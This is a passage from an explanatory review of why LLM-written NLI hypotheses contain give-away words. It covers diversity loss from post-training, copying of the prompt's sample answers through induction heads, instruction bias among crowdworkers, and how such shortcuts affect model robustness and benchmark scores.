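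Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference training reduces variety because people favour familiar text. They tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and found that answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful.

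To work out the consequences, they write the reward that an answer y to a request x receives in training as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

leaving out a noise term. Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. With two different base models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, in both cases with a margin of 0.07.

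Preference training increases the reward but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a weight β. The best possible result of this compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the reward turns this into

π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities, in favor of more familiar text. A temperature setting also raises probabilities to a power, so for these answers the training works like a temperature of 1/γ.

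False captions are an example of such a tie, since swimming, cooking and sleeping all contradict the hiking caption. If α and β are equal, so γ is 2, and the base model gives the five activities the probabilities in the table above, training raises the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.60. Sampling from the trained model at temperature 0.75 and top-p 0.9 raises it to 0.78 and leaves B as the only alternative.

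The calculation assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum and that α measures only familiarity. The second assumption is doubtful because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. If the clearer answer also tends to be more probable, some of α reflects real quality.

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety directly, in poems by successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Their score is 100% minus the average similarity between the poems' embeddings. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the score, but the larger absolute drop came before any training on preference data, so human raters' preference for familiar text can't explain it.

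In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety across 13 versions of Olmo 3, a smaller open model, on 15 tasks. One line of versions, Think, learned to reason in writing before answering, using examples from only two other models. In that line, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, and preference training removed another 4%. In the other line, Instruct, whose examples came from more sources, the losses were 38% and 23%. Both lines ended with little more than a third of the original variety. The two lines aren't fully comparable, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from a Think model. Versions that skipped both stages kept 93% of the variety on average, but they were much worse at following instructions and at arithmetic.

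Whether preference training causes most of the loss of variety seems to depend on the training that came before it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it.

A loss of variety is not always bad, since a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the loss was mostly in the range of correct answers. On a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained. For contradictions, the loss of variety among correct answers is the relevant one, because the swimming-pool captions replaced others that were just as correct.

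### From poems to benchmark data

These experiments measured poems, stories, summaries and solutions to problems, mostly by how similar the answers were in meaning. None of them counted phrases in NLI hypotheses, so applying the results to "swimming in a pool" is an inference. It is reasonable because all three LLMs in the SNLI experiment were assistants that had been through further training of some kind, and because there are many equally good ways to write a false caption.

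One result from Karouzos and colleagues fits less well. They found a loss of variety in ideas but not in wording. In Think's stories, the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This suggests GPT-4 would describe a favourite scene in many ways, but it used the same four words over and over. The length of the texts may explain the difference, since a story leaves much more room to vary the wording than a nine-word caption about swimming.

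*Verbalized Sampling* includes a test on generated data, with 1,000 mathematics problems each from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three smaller models trained on problems from ordinary requests, one problem per request, averaged 30.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 32.8% without that training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the problems' lack of variety. This harm differs from the harm caused by a shortcut feature, because a mathematics problem has no label that a stock phrase could reveal.

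One could measure how much of the repetition comes from later training by having the base and finished versions of an open model write false captions for the same photos, then counting the phrases in each set. The base version would need some worked examples to do the task. If it also described a fifth of its subjects as swimming, that preference would have to come from the pretraining text or from the task.

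Researchers can trace a stock phrase to its source when the training data is public. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, an open model kept writing stories about lighthouses and a character named Elias, and Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-4's repeated mentions of swimming pools, because its training data is secret. Mistral's repeated mentions of a bench may come from the prompt, where the sample contradiction has pets "sitting on a couch".

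### Do different LLMs repeat the same phrases?

If all LLMs favoured the same phrases, switching models would not change the stock phrases in a dataset, and using several models would help little. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that this is a real risk. The average similarity between two different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. The paper does not establish why this happens, but mentions shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes.

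Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism applies to these averages too. Answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and the least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* are barely above that. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from somewhat different sets of requests and models.

Another of the paper's measures points to differences between models. The researchers pooled 50 answers from each of the 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about 8 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and from only one if the models' answers had nothing in common. The actual figure is closer to one than to 22.

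The stock contradictions in the SNLI experiment also look more like habits of individual models. All three LLMs used the same captions, instructions and sampling settings, but neither "swimming" nor "pool" is among the ten most frequent give-away words for contradiction in Llama's or Mistral's data.

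## How do examples in the prompt become give-away words?

Some of the LLMs' give-away words come straight from the prompt. The instructions for SNLI's crowdworkers, which Proebsting and Poliak reused for the LLMs, explain the task with one worked caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." It has three sample answers:

- definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
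- definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The LLMs' prompt contains each of these answers twice, first in the workers' instructions and then in the paragraphs that Proebsting and Poliak added to specify the output format. In those paragraphs, the answers follow the keys "true", "maybe" and "false". The prompt ends with the new caption, and the LLM writes its own answers after the same three keys.

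Each sample answer illustrates only one label. If an LLM reuses a word from "There are animals outdoors" mainly when it writes true captions, the word becomes a clue to entailment. Seven words from the sample answers became give-away words for at least one LLM. The table gives the number of uses and the conditional probability of the label.

| Word | Label of its sample answer | Give-away word for that label in |
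|---|---|---|
| There | entailment | Mistral (16,707 uses, 0.99), GPT-4 (3,794, 0.86) |
| outdoors | entailment | GPT-4 (8,182, 0.97), Llama-2 (2,390, 0.93), Mistral (1,055, 0.87) |
| to | neutral | GPT-4 (7,087, 0.85) |
| catch | neutral | Llama-2 (622, 0.95) |
| The | contradiction | Mistral (38,491, 0.81) |
| sitting | contradiction | Mistral (14,564, 0.83) |
| couch | contradiction | Mistral (2,330, 0.91), SNLI workers (477, 0.81) |

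### Counting the prompt words

In an appendix to their preprint, Proebsting and Poliak mark the give-away words that appear in the prompt. They mark 10 of the 90 words listed for the LLMs and 1 of the 30 listed for SNLI's workers. Each marked word points to the same label as the sample answer that contains it.

In the main text of the preprint, Proebsting and Poliak also count Llama's "Someone" as a prompt word, and they repeat this in the 2025 version. This is a mistake because the sample answer has "Some". The appendix correctly leaves "Someone" unmarked. Llama might still have produced "Someone" by copying "Some" and adding "one", since a token can be a piece of a word, but nobody seems to have checked.

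The marks appear to cover only the sample answers. The rest of the prompt contains seven more of the LLMs' give-away words: "be", "could", "not" and "no" from Mistral's list, "for" and "from" from GPT-4's, and "Three" from Llama's. Most of these are so common that any prompt of this length would contain several. But "be", like Mistral's "may", seems to come from the "might be" in the instructions, and 97% of its 5,154 uses are in neutral hypotheses.

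The LLMs also differ greatly in how much of their give-away word use comes from marked words, which a count of words doesn't show. Mistral's five marked words make up 58% of all uses of its thirty give-away words. The share is 16% for GPT-4 and 4% for Llama, below the 7% for SNLI's workers.

Copying from the prompt therefore can't be the main reason the LLMs' data is so easy to classify. If it were, one would expect Mistral's hypotheses to be the easiest to label without the premise, but of the three LLMs' hypotheses, they are the hardest for both naive Bayes and BERT.

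### How much copying makes a give-away word?

A simple model shows why some copied words become strong clues and others don't. Suppose that without copying, a word would appear in a share b of the hypotheses under every label, and that copying adds a share c under one label only. The probability of that label given the word is then

p(l|w) = (b + c) / (3b + c).

This reaches 0.8 when c is seven times b, so a rare word needs much less copying than a common one. If "couch" would otherwise appear in 0.5% of hypotheses, adding it to another 3.5% of contradictions is enough. Mistral used "The" in about 70% of its contradictions and, on average, about 8% of its other hypotheses. If contradictions would otherwise have had the same 8%, something added "The" to about 62% of them.

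The word "are" appears in all three sample answers, so copying it would add about the same share under each label and leave the probability of each label at one third. It isn't on any of the LLMs' lists of give-away words. "On" appears only in the false sample answer, but it isn't on the lists either, probably because it's so common in descriptions of photos that copying doesn't outweigh its other uses.

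In the model, a word would be equally common under every label if there were no copying, which isn't always realistic. "There are" is a natural way to begin a vague, safe statement, and a purpose introduced by "to" is a natural way to add an uncertain detail. For such words, c includes the effect of the task itself as well as any copying.

### Induction heads

To explain why words from the prompt's examples become give-away words, Proebsting and Poliak point to LLMs' well-documented tendency to copy features of their context. Among other work, they cite *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022), which describes a mechanism that could produce such copying.

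An LLM processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, components that find relevant earlier tokens and bring information from them to the current position. An *induction head* is an attention head that helps the model continue a sequence it has already seen. Suppose the text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again:

1. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it. The record at B says that A came before.
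2. At the second A, the induction head looks for a token whose record matches A, and finds B.
3. The induction head raises the probability that the model will write B next.

If a story gives a character an invented surname, the model can complete the name when the first name appears again, even though the full name was not in its training data. This basic mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Some attention heads also seem to match several tokens at once, or tokens that are similar rather than identical.

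The SNLI prompt contains many sequences that an induction head could copy. After Mistral writes the key "false" and an opening quotation mark, an induction head would make "The" more likely, because "The" follows the same sequence in the prompt. Suppose the model then writes "The women are". In the sample answers, "animals", "running" and "sitting" each follow "are", but only "sitting" does so in the false one, so a head that matches more of the context would favour it. "Sitting" would then make "on" more likely, and "on" would make "a" more likely.

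The next word in the prompt is "couch", but Mistral wrote "bench" more than three times as often. An induction head only raises a token's probability, and the rest of the network can make another token more likely. A bench may have better suited the outdoor scenes in many of the captions.

On this account, copying should be strongest at the first word, where the preceding key is exactly the same as in the prompt. Mistral's data fits, since "There" and "The" are its most common sample-answer words and alone are enough to label most of its hypotheses correctly. "Some" fits less well, because it isn't on any LLM's list even though it follows "maybe" in the prompt just as "The" follows "false". This may be because "Some" is awkward for a caption about one person, whereas "The" and "There" suit almost any caption, or because the LLMs also used "Some" under the other labels.

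Proebsting and Poliak suggested copying as a possible explanation but did not test it. In the 2025 version, they say only that it might explain "There". The weights of Llama-2 and Mistral are public, so researchers could look for induction heads in these models, switch them off and see whether "There" and "The" become less common. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4.

### Benches and swimming pools

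The two most repeated contradictions seem to have different origins. Mistral's "sitting on a bench" is the prompt's "sitting on a couch" with one noun changed. "Bench" isn't in the prompt, so the count of prompt words doesn't include it. GPT-4's "swimming in a pool" can't have come from the prompt in this way, because the prompt contains neither "swimming" nor "pool". It more likely comes from GPT-4's own tendencies.

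The sentence structure may still come partly from the prompt. "Two women are swimming in a pool" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" both have a subject, "are", an activity and a place. But so do many photo captions, including the one about hiking in the wilderness, so GPT-4 could have taken the structure from the captions instead.

The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model given one or a few examples may repeat their patterns, but that reusing a prompt without examples may also produce little variety. *MetaSynth* (2025) proposes that low diversity comes mainly from the examples used to start the generation and from fixed prompt templates.

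It is hard to tell from a single sentence whether Llama copied the sample answer or just described the scene. Its true caption for the hikers, "There are people outdoors", differs from the sample answer by one word. Llama may have copied it, but the hikers are outdoors, and a crowdworker wrote "There are two women outdoors" for the same caption.

### People follow examples too

Gururangan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the sample answers had probably also primed the workers. The sample answer for entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs, and the workers' entailed hypotheses often did the same. Their neutral hypotheses often added a purpose, as the neutral sample answer does.

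In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in 14 crowdsourced benchmarks, most of them for question answering. They call it *instruction bias*. For each benchmark, they found the most common pattern of two or more words in the examples in the workers' instructions (8.4 examples on average), then searched the finished benchmark for that pattern and close variants.

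On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the examples that workers wrote. In MC-TACO, a benchmark about time, all three example questions about duration began with "how long did", and 87.6% of the workers' duration questions used "how long". In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom or what a phrase refers to, the share of questions that opened with "What is the name" or a variant rose from about 36% in the instruction examples to 59% in the workers' questions.

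The 60.5% average probably overstates how much the workers copied, because some of the patterns, such as "What" followed by "is", "did" or a similar verb, would be common in almost any collection of English questions. But Parmar and colleagues counted only one pattern per benchmark (or per question type in MC-TACO), so they missed any others that workers picked up.

A small experiment tested how common the patterns would be without examples. Ten graduate students in natural language processing wrote questions from the instructions for MC-TACO's duration questions and for Quoref, with the examples either included or removed.

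| Task and pattern | With examples (%) | Without examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, "how long" | 68 | 38 |
| Quoref, "What is the name" | 32 | 8 |

With examples, the students' questions also had fewer different patterns, 4 instead of 10 for MC-TACO and 5 instead of 9 for Quoref.

The comparison separates the effect of the examples from that of the task, though ten students are a small sample and they aren't crowdworkers. Even without examples, more than a third of the duration questions used "how long", since it's the obvious way to ask about duration. The examples raised that share by 30 percentage points. "What is the name" was rare without examples, so the examples probably caused most of its uses in the other condition.

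Psychologists and design researchers have seen similar effects outside data collection. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which product developers who saw existing products came up with fewer and less original ideas. The paper calls this *fixation* and compares it to how an LLM's earlier text influences what the model writes next.

People follow examples too, but "couch" is the only sample-answer word on the SNLI workers' list. One reason may be that workers had seen the example less recently. A worker could read the instructions once and then write hundreds of sentences, drawing more and more on their own habits, while an LLM has the sample answers in its context every time, shortly before the new caption. SNLI's many workers also probably picked up different parts of the example, or ignored it. Some of the example's influence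 may also appear as weaker clues. "Outdoors", for example, falls short of 0.8 in SNLI but is one of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of entailment.

### The missing comparison

Proebsting and Poliak didn't run an experiment like the one with the students, and they left a comparison of several prompts to future work. So they can show that the LLMs' words match the sample answers, but not how many of those words the LLMs would have used without seeing the answers.

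The missing control experiment would give the same model the same captions with different sample answers, or with none. For instance, the sample false answer could be "Both animals are asleep in a car". If Mistral's "The" and "sitting" came from the prompt, they should become much less common in its contradictions, and "Both", "asleep" and "car" should become more common. GPT-4's mentions of swimming pools should be largely unaffected. The original effect is so large that a few hundred captions per prompt would show whether it disappears.

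*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment of this kind on tables instead of text. The researchers gave four open models, including Mistral-7B, 20 to 80 sample rows of data about people and had them generate 5,000 new rows for each setting. Changing the share of people of a certain race in the sample rows changed the share in the generated rows roughly in proportion.

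A second test is closer to the problem of give-away words because it links a feature to a label. Recasens and colleagues varied the share of women with a high income in the sample rows and kept the men's share at one half. In the rows that Mixtral-8x7B generated, the women's share rose as it rose in the sample rows, while the men's share stayed near one half. The models reproduced the link between sex and income, as Mistral may have done with the link between "The" and contradiction. The effect was stronger with 80 sample rows than with 20.

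They describe the output approximately as

D_G ≈ (1 − α_k) D_0 + α_k Φ(D_P).

D_G is the distribution of the generated data, D_0 is what the model would produce without examples, and Φ(D_P) is what it derives from the examples in the prompt. The weight α_k lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of examples, k. Recasens and colleagues use the formula to think about the problem and don't estimate α_k directly. In the SNLI experiment, GPT-4's swimming pools would come from the first term and many of Mistral's benches from the second.

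In the income test, the largest model followed the sample rows most closely, and Mixtral followed them more closely than the smaller Mistral-7B. In the SNLI experiment, however, the smallest model seems to have copied most. The prompts were very different, since the SNLI prompt gave a single worked caption and the income prompt gave dozens of rows. A larger model may be better at recognising which features of a single example are incidental.

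In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators*, Alhindi, Muresan and Nakov (2023) had GPT-3.5 write examples of fallacies, such as appeals to an irrelevant authority, from prompts with zero, one, two or five existing examples. When they reused an example in several prompts, the output became repetitive, and classifiers trained on it did worse. They therefore limited the output to 100 new examples per fallacy for each source dataset. In the SNLI experiment, by contrast, each LLM received the same worked caption more than 44,000 times.

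Alhindi and colleagues also found that the new text resembled the examples more closely when the prompt contained two or five of them than when it contained one. Part of this difference arises because they counted only the highest similarity to any example in the prompt, and the highest of five scores will tend to exceed a single score even without more copying. But they also read the output and saw that GPT-3.5 tended to imitate just one of the examples it had received.

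Leaving out the examples entirely also made the generated data less useful for training. On a dataset of logical fallacies, a classifier trained with the additional data reached an average F1 of 0.76 when each GPT-3.5 prompt contained one example, 0.69 when it contained five, and 0.62 when it contained none. Without any generated data, the score was 0.45.

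## Do these shortcuts mislead models and test scores?

In practice, the concern is that training on the data could teach models that receive both sentences the shortcuts instead of the task, and that testing on it could inflate their scores. Proebsting and Poliak did not measure how their LLM-elicited data affects a model's robustness, so the evidence comes from other datasets.

### Do models that receive the premise use it?

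In a thought experiment, Srikanth and Rudinger imagine a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. If the person never sees the premises, they can only cheat, but if they see the full examples, they may still learn to do the task properly.

To test which of these a model does, they trained RoBERTa, a neural network similar to BERT, on SNLI. It labelled 91% of the test pairs correctly when it had both sentences, compared with 70% for a copy trained on the hypotheses alone. The premise helps overall, but the model might still ignore it whenever the hypothesis contains a strong clue.

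They therefore picked test pairs that the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain clues. They then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, keeping the hypothesis the same. In one pair, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", and the premise had the girl walking her ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which turns a contradiction into an entailment. They made 300 such edits, 50 for each possible change of label.

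A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would give the same answer before and after the edit. If it was right before, it would now be wrong, so its score would be close to zero. The bag-of-words classifier, which technically had both sentences, scored 16%. RoBERTa did much better:

| Label before the edit | Label after the edit | RoBERTa's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76 |
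| entailment | contradiction | 76 |
| neutral | entailment | 42 |
| neutral | contradiction | 78 |
| contradiction | entailment | 90 |
| contradiction | neutral | 78 |

Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for neutral hypotheses that became entailments. The average was 73%, which is far too high for a model that ignores the premise but 18 points below the same model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs. Shortcuts could explain part of the drop, because RoBERTa may have kept treating an added motive or detail as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise stated it. The edited premises may also be harder to understand than photo captions.

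Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the handwritten edits with an automatic test that swaps the premise for a random one from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled "neutral", so a model that first answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. The model's *attentiveness* is the share of these answers that change.

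They tested 12 models on each of several datasets. On MultiNLI, where the best hypothesis-only classifier beat the majority class by 26 points, attentiveness ranged from 47% to 82%. On WANLI, where the best such classifier beat it by only 7 points, every model that had learned the task scored about 98% or more for attentiveness. GPT-3 wrote WANLI's examples and crowdworkers revised and labelled them, so training on partly LLM-written text doesn't necessarily make models inattentive. Strong clues don't always make them inattentive either. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, also scored about 98% or more, although a classifier could do very well on it from the questions alone.

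The two studies report similar results for RoBERTa, though they seem to disagree. The model was right on 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI pairs, and it changed 73% of its answers in the MultiNLI swap test. The match is partly luck, since the tests and datasets differ. Still, both results suggest that the premise usually decides the model's answer, but that the model does not use it in a sizeable minority of cases.

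An ordinary accuracy score can hide this. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the MultiNLI training data, the attentiveness of the model T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%. When GPT-3 was given nine worked examples in the prompt instead of none, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 54% to 77%, but its attentiveness fell from 93% to 62%.

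### Why GPT-4's version of SNLI could be worse

These results come from datasets whose clues are much weaker than those in GPT-4's hypotheses. A model learns from its errors. On SNLI, a model that ignores the premise gets about 30% of the labels wrong, so it can improve a lot by learning to compare the premise with the hypothesis. On GPT-4's data, BERT got only 4% wrong without the premise, and about 6% of the labels in the hand-checked sample were themselves incorrect, so a model trained on that data would have almost nothing to gain from reading the premise.

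This is a prediction based on the accuracies. An easy test would be to train RoBERTa on GPT-4's pairs and evaluate it on Srikanth and Rudinger's 300 edited pairs. If the model learned mainly the shortcuts, its accuracy should fall well below 73%.

The automatic swap test would not work here. Elazar and colleagues considered using SNLI but found that only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they checked were really neutral. Both sentences in a pair are supposed to describe the same photo, so a model that kept answering "contradiction" for GPT-4's swimming-pool sentences would often be right.

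### Shortcuts that need both sentences

A model can also learn shortcuts that no hypothesis-only classifier can find. Besides their version of SNLI with the label written in the premise, Feng and colleagues made one in which the label is split between the two sentences. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

| Code word in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
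|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | D | F |
| C | D | F | B |
| E | F | B | D |

The last three columns give the code word in the hypothesis. B, D and F each appear once under each label, so the hypothesis code word alone doesn't predict the label. A, C and E each go with all three labels, so the premise code word alone doesn't predict it either. But a model given both sentences can look up the label from the pair of code words without understanding any of the original text.

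Real clues of this kind are less clear-cut. When Feng and colleagues gave a classifier the premise's last noun as well as the hypothesis, it correctly labeled 15% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". Children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it, and crying contradicts that. The hypothesis-only classifier had guessed "entailment", and adding the noun corrected the error.

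Contradictions that swap women for men, which both SNLI's workers and the LLMs wrote, are another example. A model that sees both sentences may therefore have more shortcuts available in the LLM-elicited data than the 86% to 96% accuracies indicate. Screening with partial-input classifiers did not protect SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, either. Its developers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of classifiers that used partial input or simple rules, but BERT solved the benchmark easily with the full input.

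### Does synthetic training data make models less robust?

Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this directly on NLI in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* They expected a model trained on LLM-written pairs to do better on ordinary examples and worse on those designed to expose a shortcut.

The shortcut they chose was *lexical overlap*, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Such pairs are usually entailments in MultiNLI, but "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer". HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on overlap and similar rules, contains many pairs like this.

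The researchers trained one copy of Llama-2 7b on MultiNLI to write new pairs, and other copies to label them. They first trained the labelling models on between zero and 391,722 MultiNLI examples, then trained each on a further 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs. These further pairs were original MultiNLI pairs, a random sample of the synthetic pairs, or a deliberately biased selection of the synthetic pairs in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did.

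Only one of the six starting models, the one that began with 20,000 examples, clearly showed the expected pattern of better scores on MultiNLI and worse ones on HANS. The model trained on all of MultiNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily as the synthetic data increased. In most settings, the original data raised accuracy on HANS more, or lowered it less, than the same amount of ordinary synthetic data. As Zhang and Pavlick had predicted, the biased data did harm accuracy, which fell towards zero on HANS pairs that overlap without being entailments.

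Their counts help explain why the ordinary synthetic data did so little harm. Full overlap occurs in 3.9% of the synthetic entailments, compared with 1.6% of the original ones, but the probability of entailment given full overlap barely changed, from about 0.90 to 0.91. The other 96% of synthetic entailments lack full overlap, so a model had to learn something else to label them.

Zhang and Pavlick's reassuring result may therefore not extend to the SNLI experiment. Their generator had learned from hundreds of thousands of crowd-written pairs, so it probably copied much of the crowd's variety. GPT-4 had only one worked caption and its own tendencies to draw on, and the single word "swimming" appears in 34% of its contradictions. Its hypotheses reveal 96% of the labels, so its dataset seems closer to the biased selection than to the random one. The comparison isn't exact, because overlap depends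 on both sentences, while "swimming" is a feature of the hypothesis alone.

### Synthetic data that trains useful models

*A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on LLM-written NLI data did well on tests that other people had built in other ways. If the data had mostly taught shortcuts, the models should have done badly on those tests. The data contained 684,929 examples in 38 kinds of text, including product reviews, legal documents, recipes and phone conversations.

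One LLM wrote the premises, in two lengths. Another, Google's FLAN-PaLM 540B, wrote the hypotheses and labels after a light form of training on MultiNLI. Three of the researchers labelled 500 examples. At least two of them agreed on 490, and FLAN-PaLM's label matched the majority label on 80% of those.

They trained T5 models of three sizes on this set and on three existing ones, and tested them on TRUE, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a text is factually consistent with a source. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random consistent example above a random inconsistent one, averaged over the 11 datasets, so guessing would score 50.

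| Training data | T5 small | T5 large | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Synthetic set | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The synthetic set was also the largest, but training on a version cut to the size of MultiNLI worked about as well. The datasets in TRUE were not made by asking anyone to write a hypothesis for a given label, so habits that come from that request should help little there. The models must have learned a good deal that applies elsewhere.

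PAWS, one part of TRUE, comes close to a test of robustness. The two sentences in each pair use nearly the same words but don't always mean the same thing, so a model that relies on word overlap does badly. On PAWS, the models trained on the synthetic set beat those trained on MultiNLI by 4 to 9 points, depending on size.

None of this measures how strong the shortcuts in the synthetic set are. The set may contain many give-away words and still be useful because it is varied, and a version with fewer of them might have been more useful. In an early trial, though, Hosseini and colleagues judged formulaic examples written by a much smaller model to be of little use for training. The model's entailments often just repeated part of the premise, and its contradictions often just added a negation.

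Their premises also varied far more than SNLI's photo captions do. No single false sentence contradicts a recipe, a contract and a film plot, so the generator had less opportunity to settle on a stock contradiction, as GPT-4 did with the swimming pool.

### A few human examples

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human-written training examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets for question answering and fact verification. Replacing up to 90% of the examples reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop. With 5,000 training examples, models did better when 125 of them (2.5%) came from people than when all were synthetic.

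Shortcuts could produce this pattern. If a phrase always goes with one label in the synthetic examples, even a few human-written exceptions would show a model that the phrase is unreliable. But the human examples could also help because models learn from them the crowd workers' annotation artifacts, a second set of shortcuts that the test questions share.

Ashok and May checked this by testing models on datasets other than the one that supplied the training examples. This can rule out artifacts peculiar to one dataset, but not habits that crowdworkers bring to every dataset. They also counted WANLI, which is partly LLM-written, as human data. The experiment shows that purely synthetic data lacks something useful, but doesn't identify what.

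A lack of variety in the synthetic data is one possible explanation. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) compares training on real and LLM-written examples on ten classification tasks. Models learned the synthetic examples faster and were more prone to overfitting, or fitting the training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. One would expect this from data full of repeated phrases, whether or not the phrases reveal the label.

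### When does a shortcut raise a test score?

In a benchmark, a shortcut can make a weak model look strong and make different models look alike. Suppose a shortcut gives the answer to a share s of the items, and a model that knows the shortcut answers the rest correctly with probability a. Its score is

s + (1 − s) × a.

If s is 0.9, a model with an a of 0.6 scores 96% and a model with an a of 0.8 scores 98%. Without the shortcut, their scores would differ by 20 points instead of 2.

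A shortcut only helps a model that has learned it, however. BERT learned from 133,629 labelled pairs that "swimming" goes with "contradiction" in GPT-4's data. An LLM tested on the evaluation pairs without that training hasn't been shown this link, so the new clues in the data would do little for its score. Inherited clues might do more, since the LLM could have learned them from SNLI or similar datasets. Developers often use recent benchmarks only for testing, which makes it harder to say how far shortcuts inflate scores on them.

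### Are LLM-written benchmarks easier?

Gill and colleagues tested five LLMs on the human and generated versions of CondaQA and DROP. They scored single questions and also *consistency*, which requires a model to answer every item in a related group correctly. A full group in CondaQA is one question asked about four versions of a passage, and a group in DROP is a question and an edited version with an extra reasoning step. DROP's F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Each cell below gives the score on the human version, then the score on the version GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

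| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA consistency | DROP F1 | DROP consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28 → 56 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34 → 60 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60 → 76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22 → 44 |

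Eighteen of the 20 scores are higher on the generated version. The main exception is Llama, whose consistency on CondaQA fell by 15 points. It also fell by 10 points on pairs of passages that differ in what is negated, and slightly on pairs that differ only in wording.

On CondaQA, the generated version also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o went from last place in accuracy to first, and Llama from first to third. In consistency, Llama went from first to last. A developer who used the generated version to choose a model would have chosen a different one. On DROP, though, the models' five F1 scores gave the same ranking in both versions.

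The samples are small, which especially weakens the result for the rankings. Each generated score is based on 44 to 66 items. The CondaQA accuracies are based on 59 questions, and four of the five models are within four questions of one another. The chat format also affected the results. When Gill and colleagues asked about each passage in a separate chat instead of a single long one, GPT-4o's accuracy on the human questions rose from 69.8% to 76.3%, which moved it from last place to second. Llama's consistency was then almost the same on the two versions, 27.9% and 27.3%, so its large drop seems to depend on the format.

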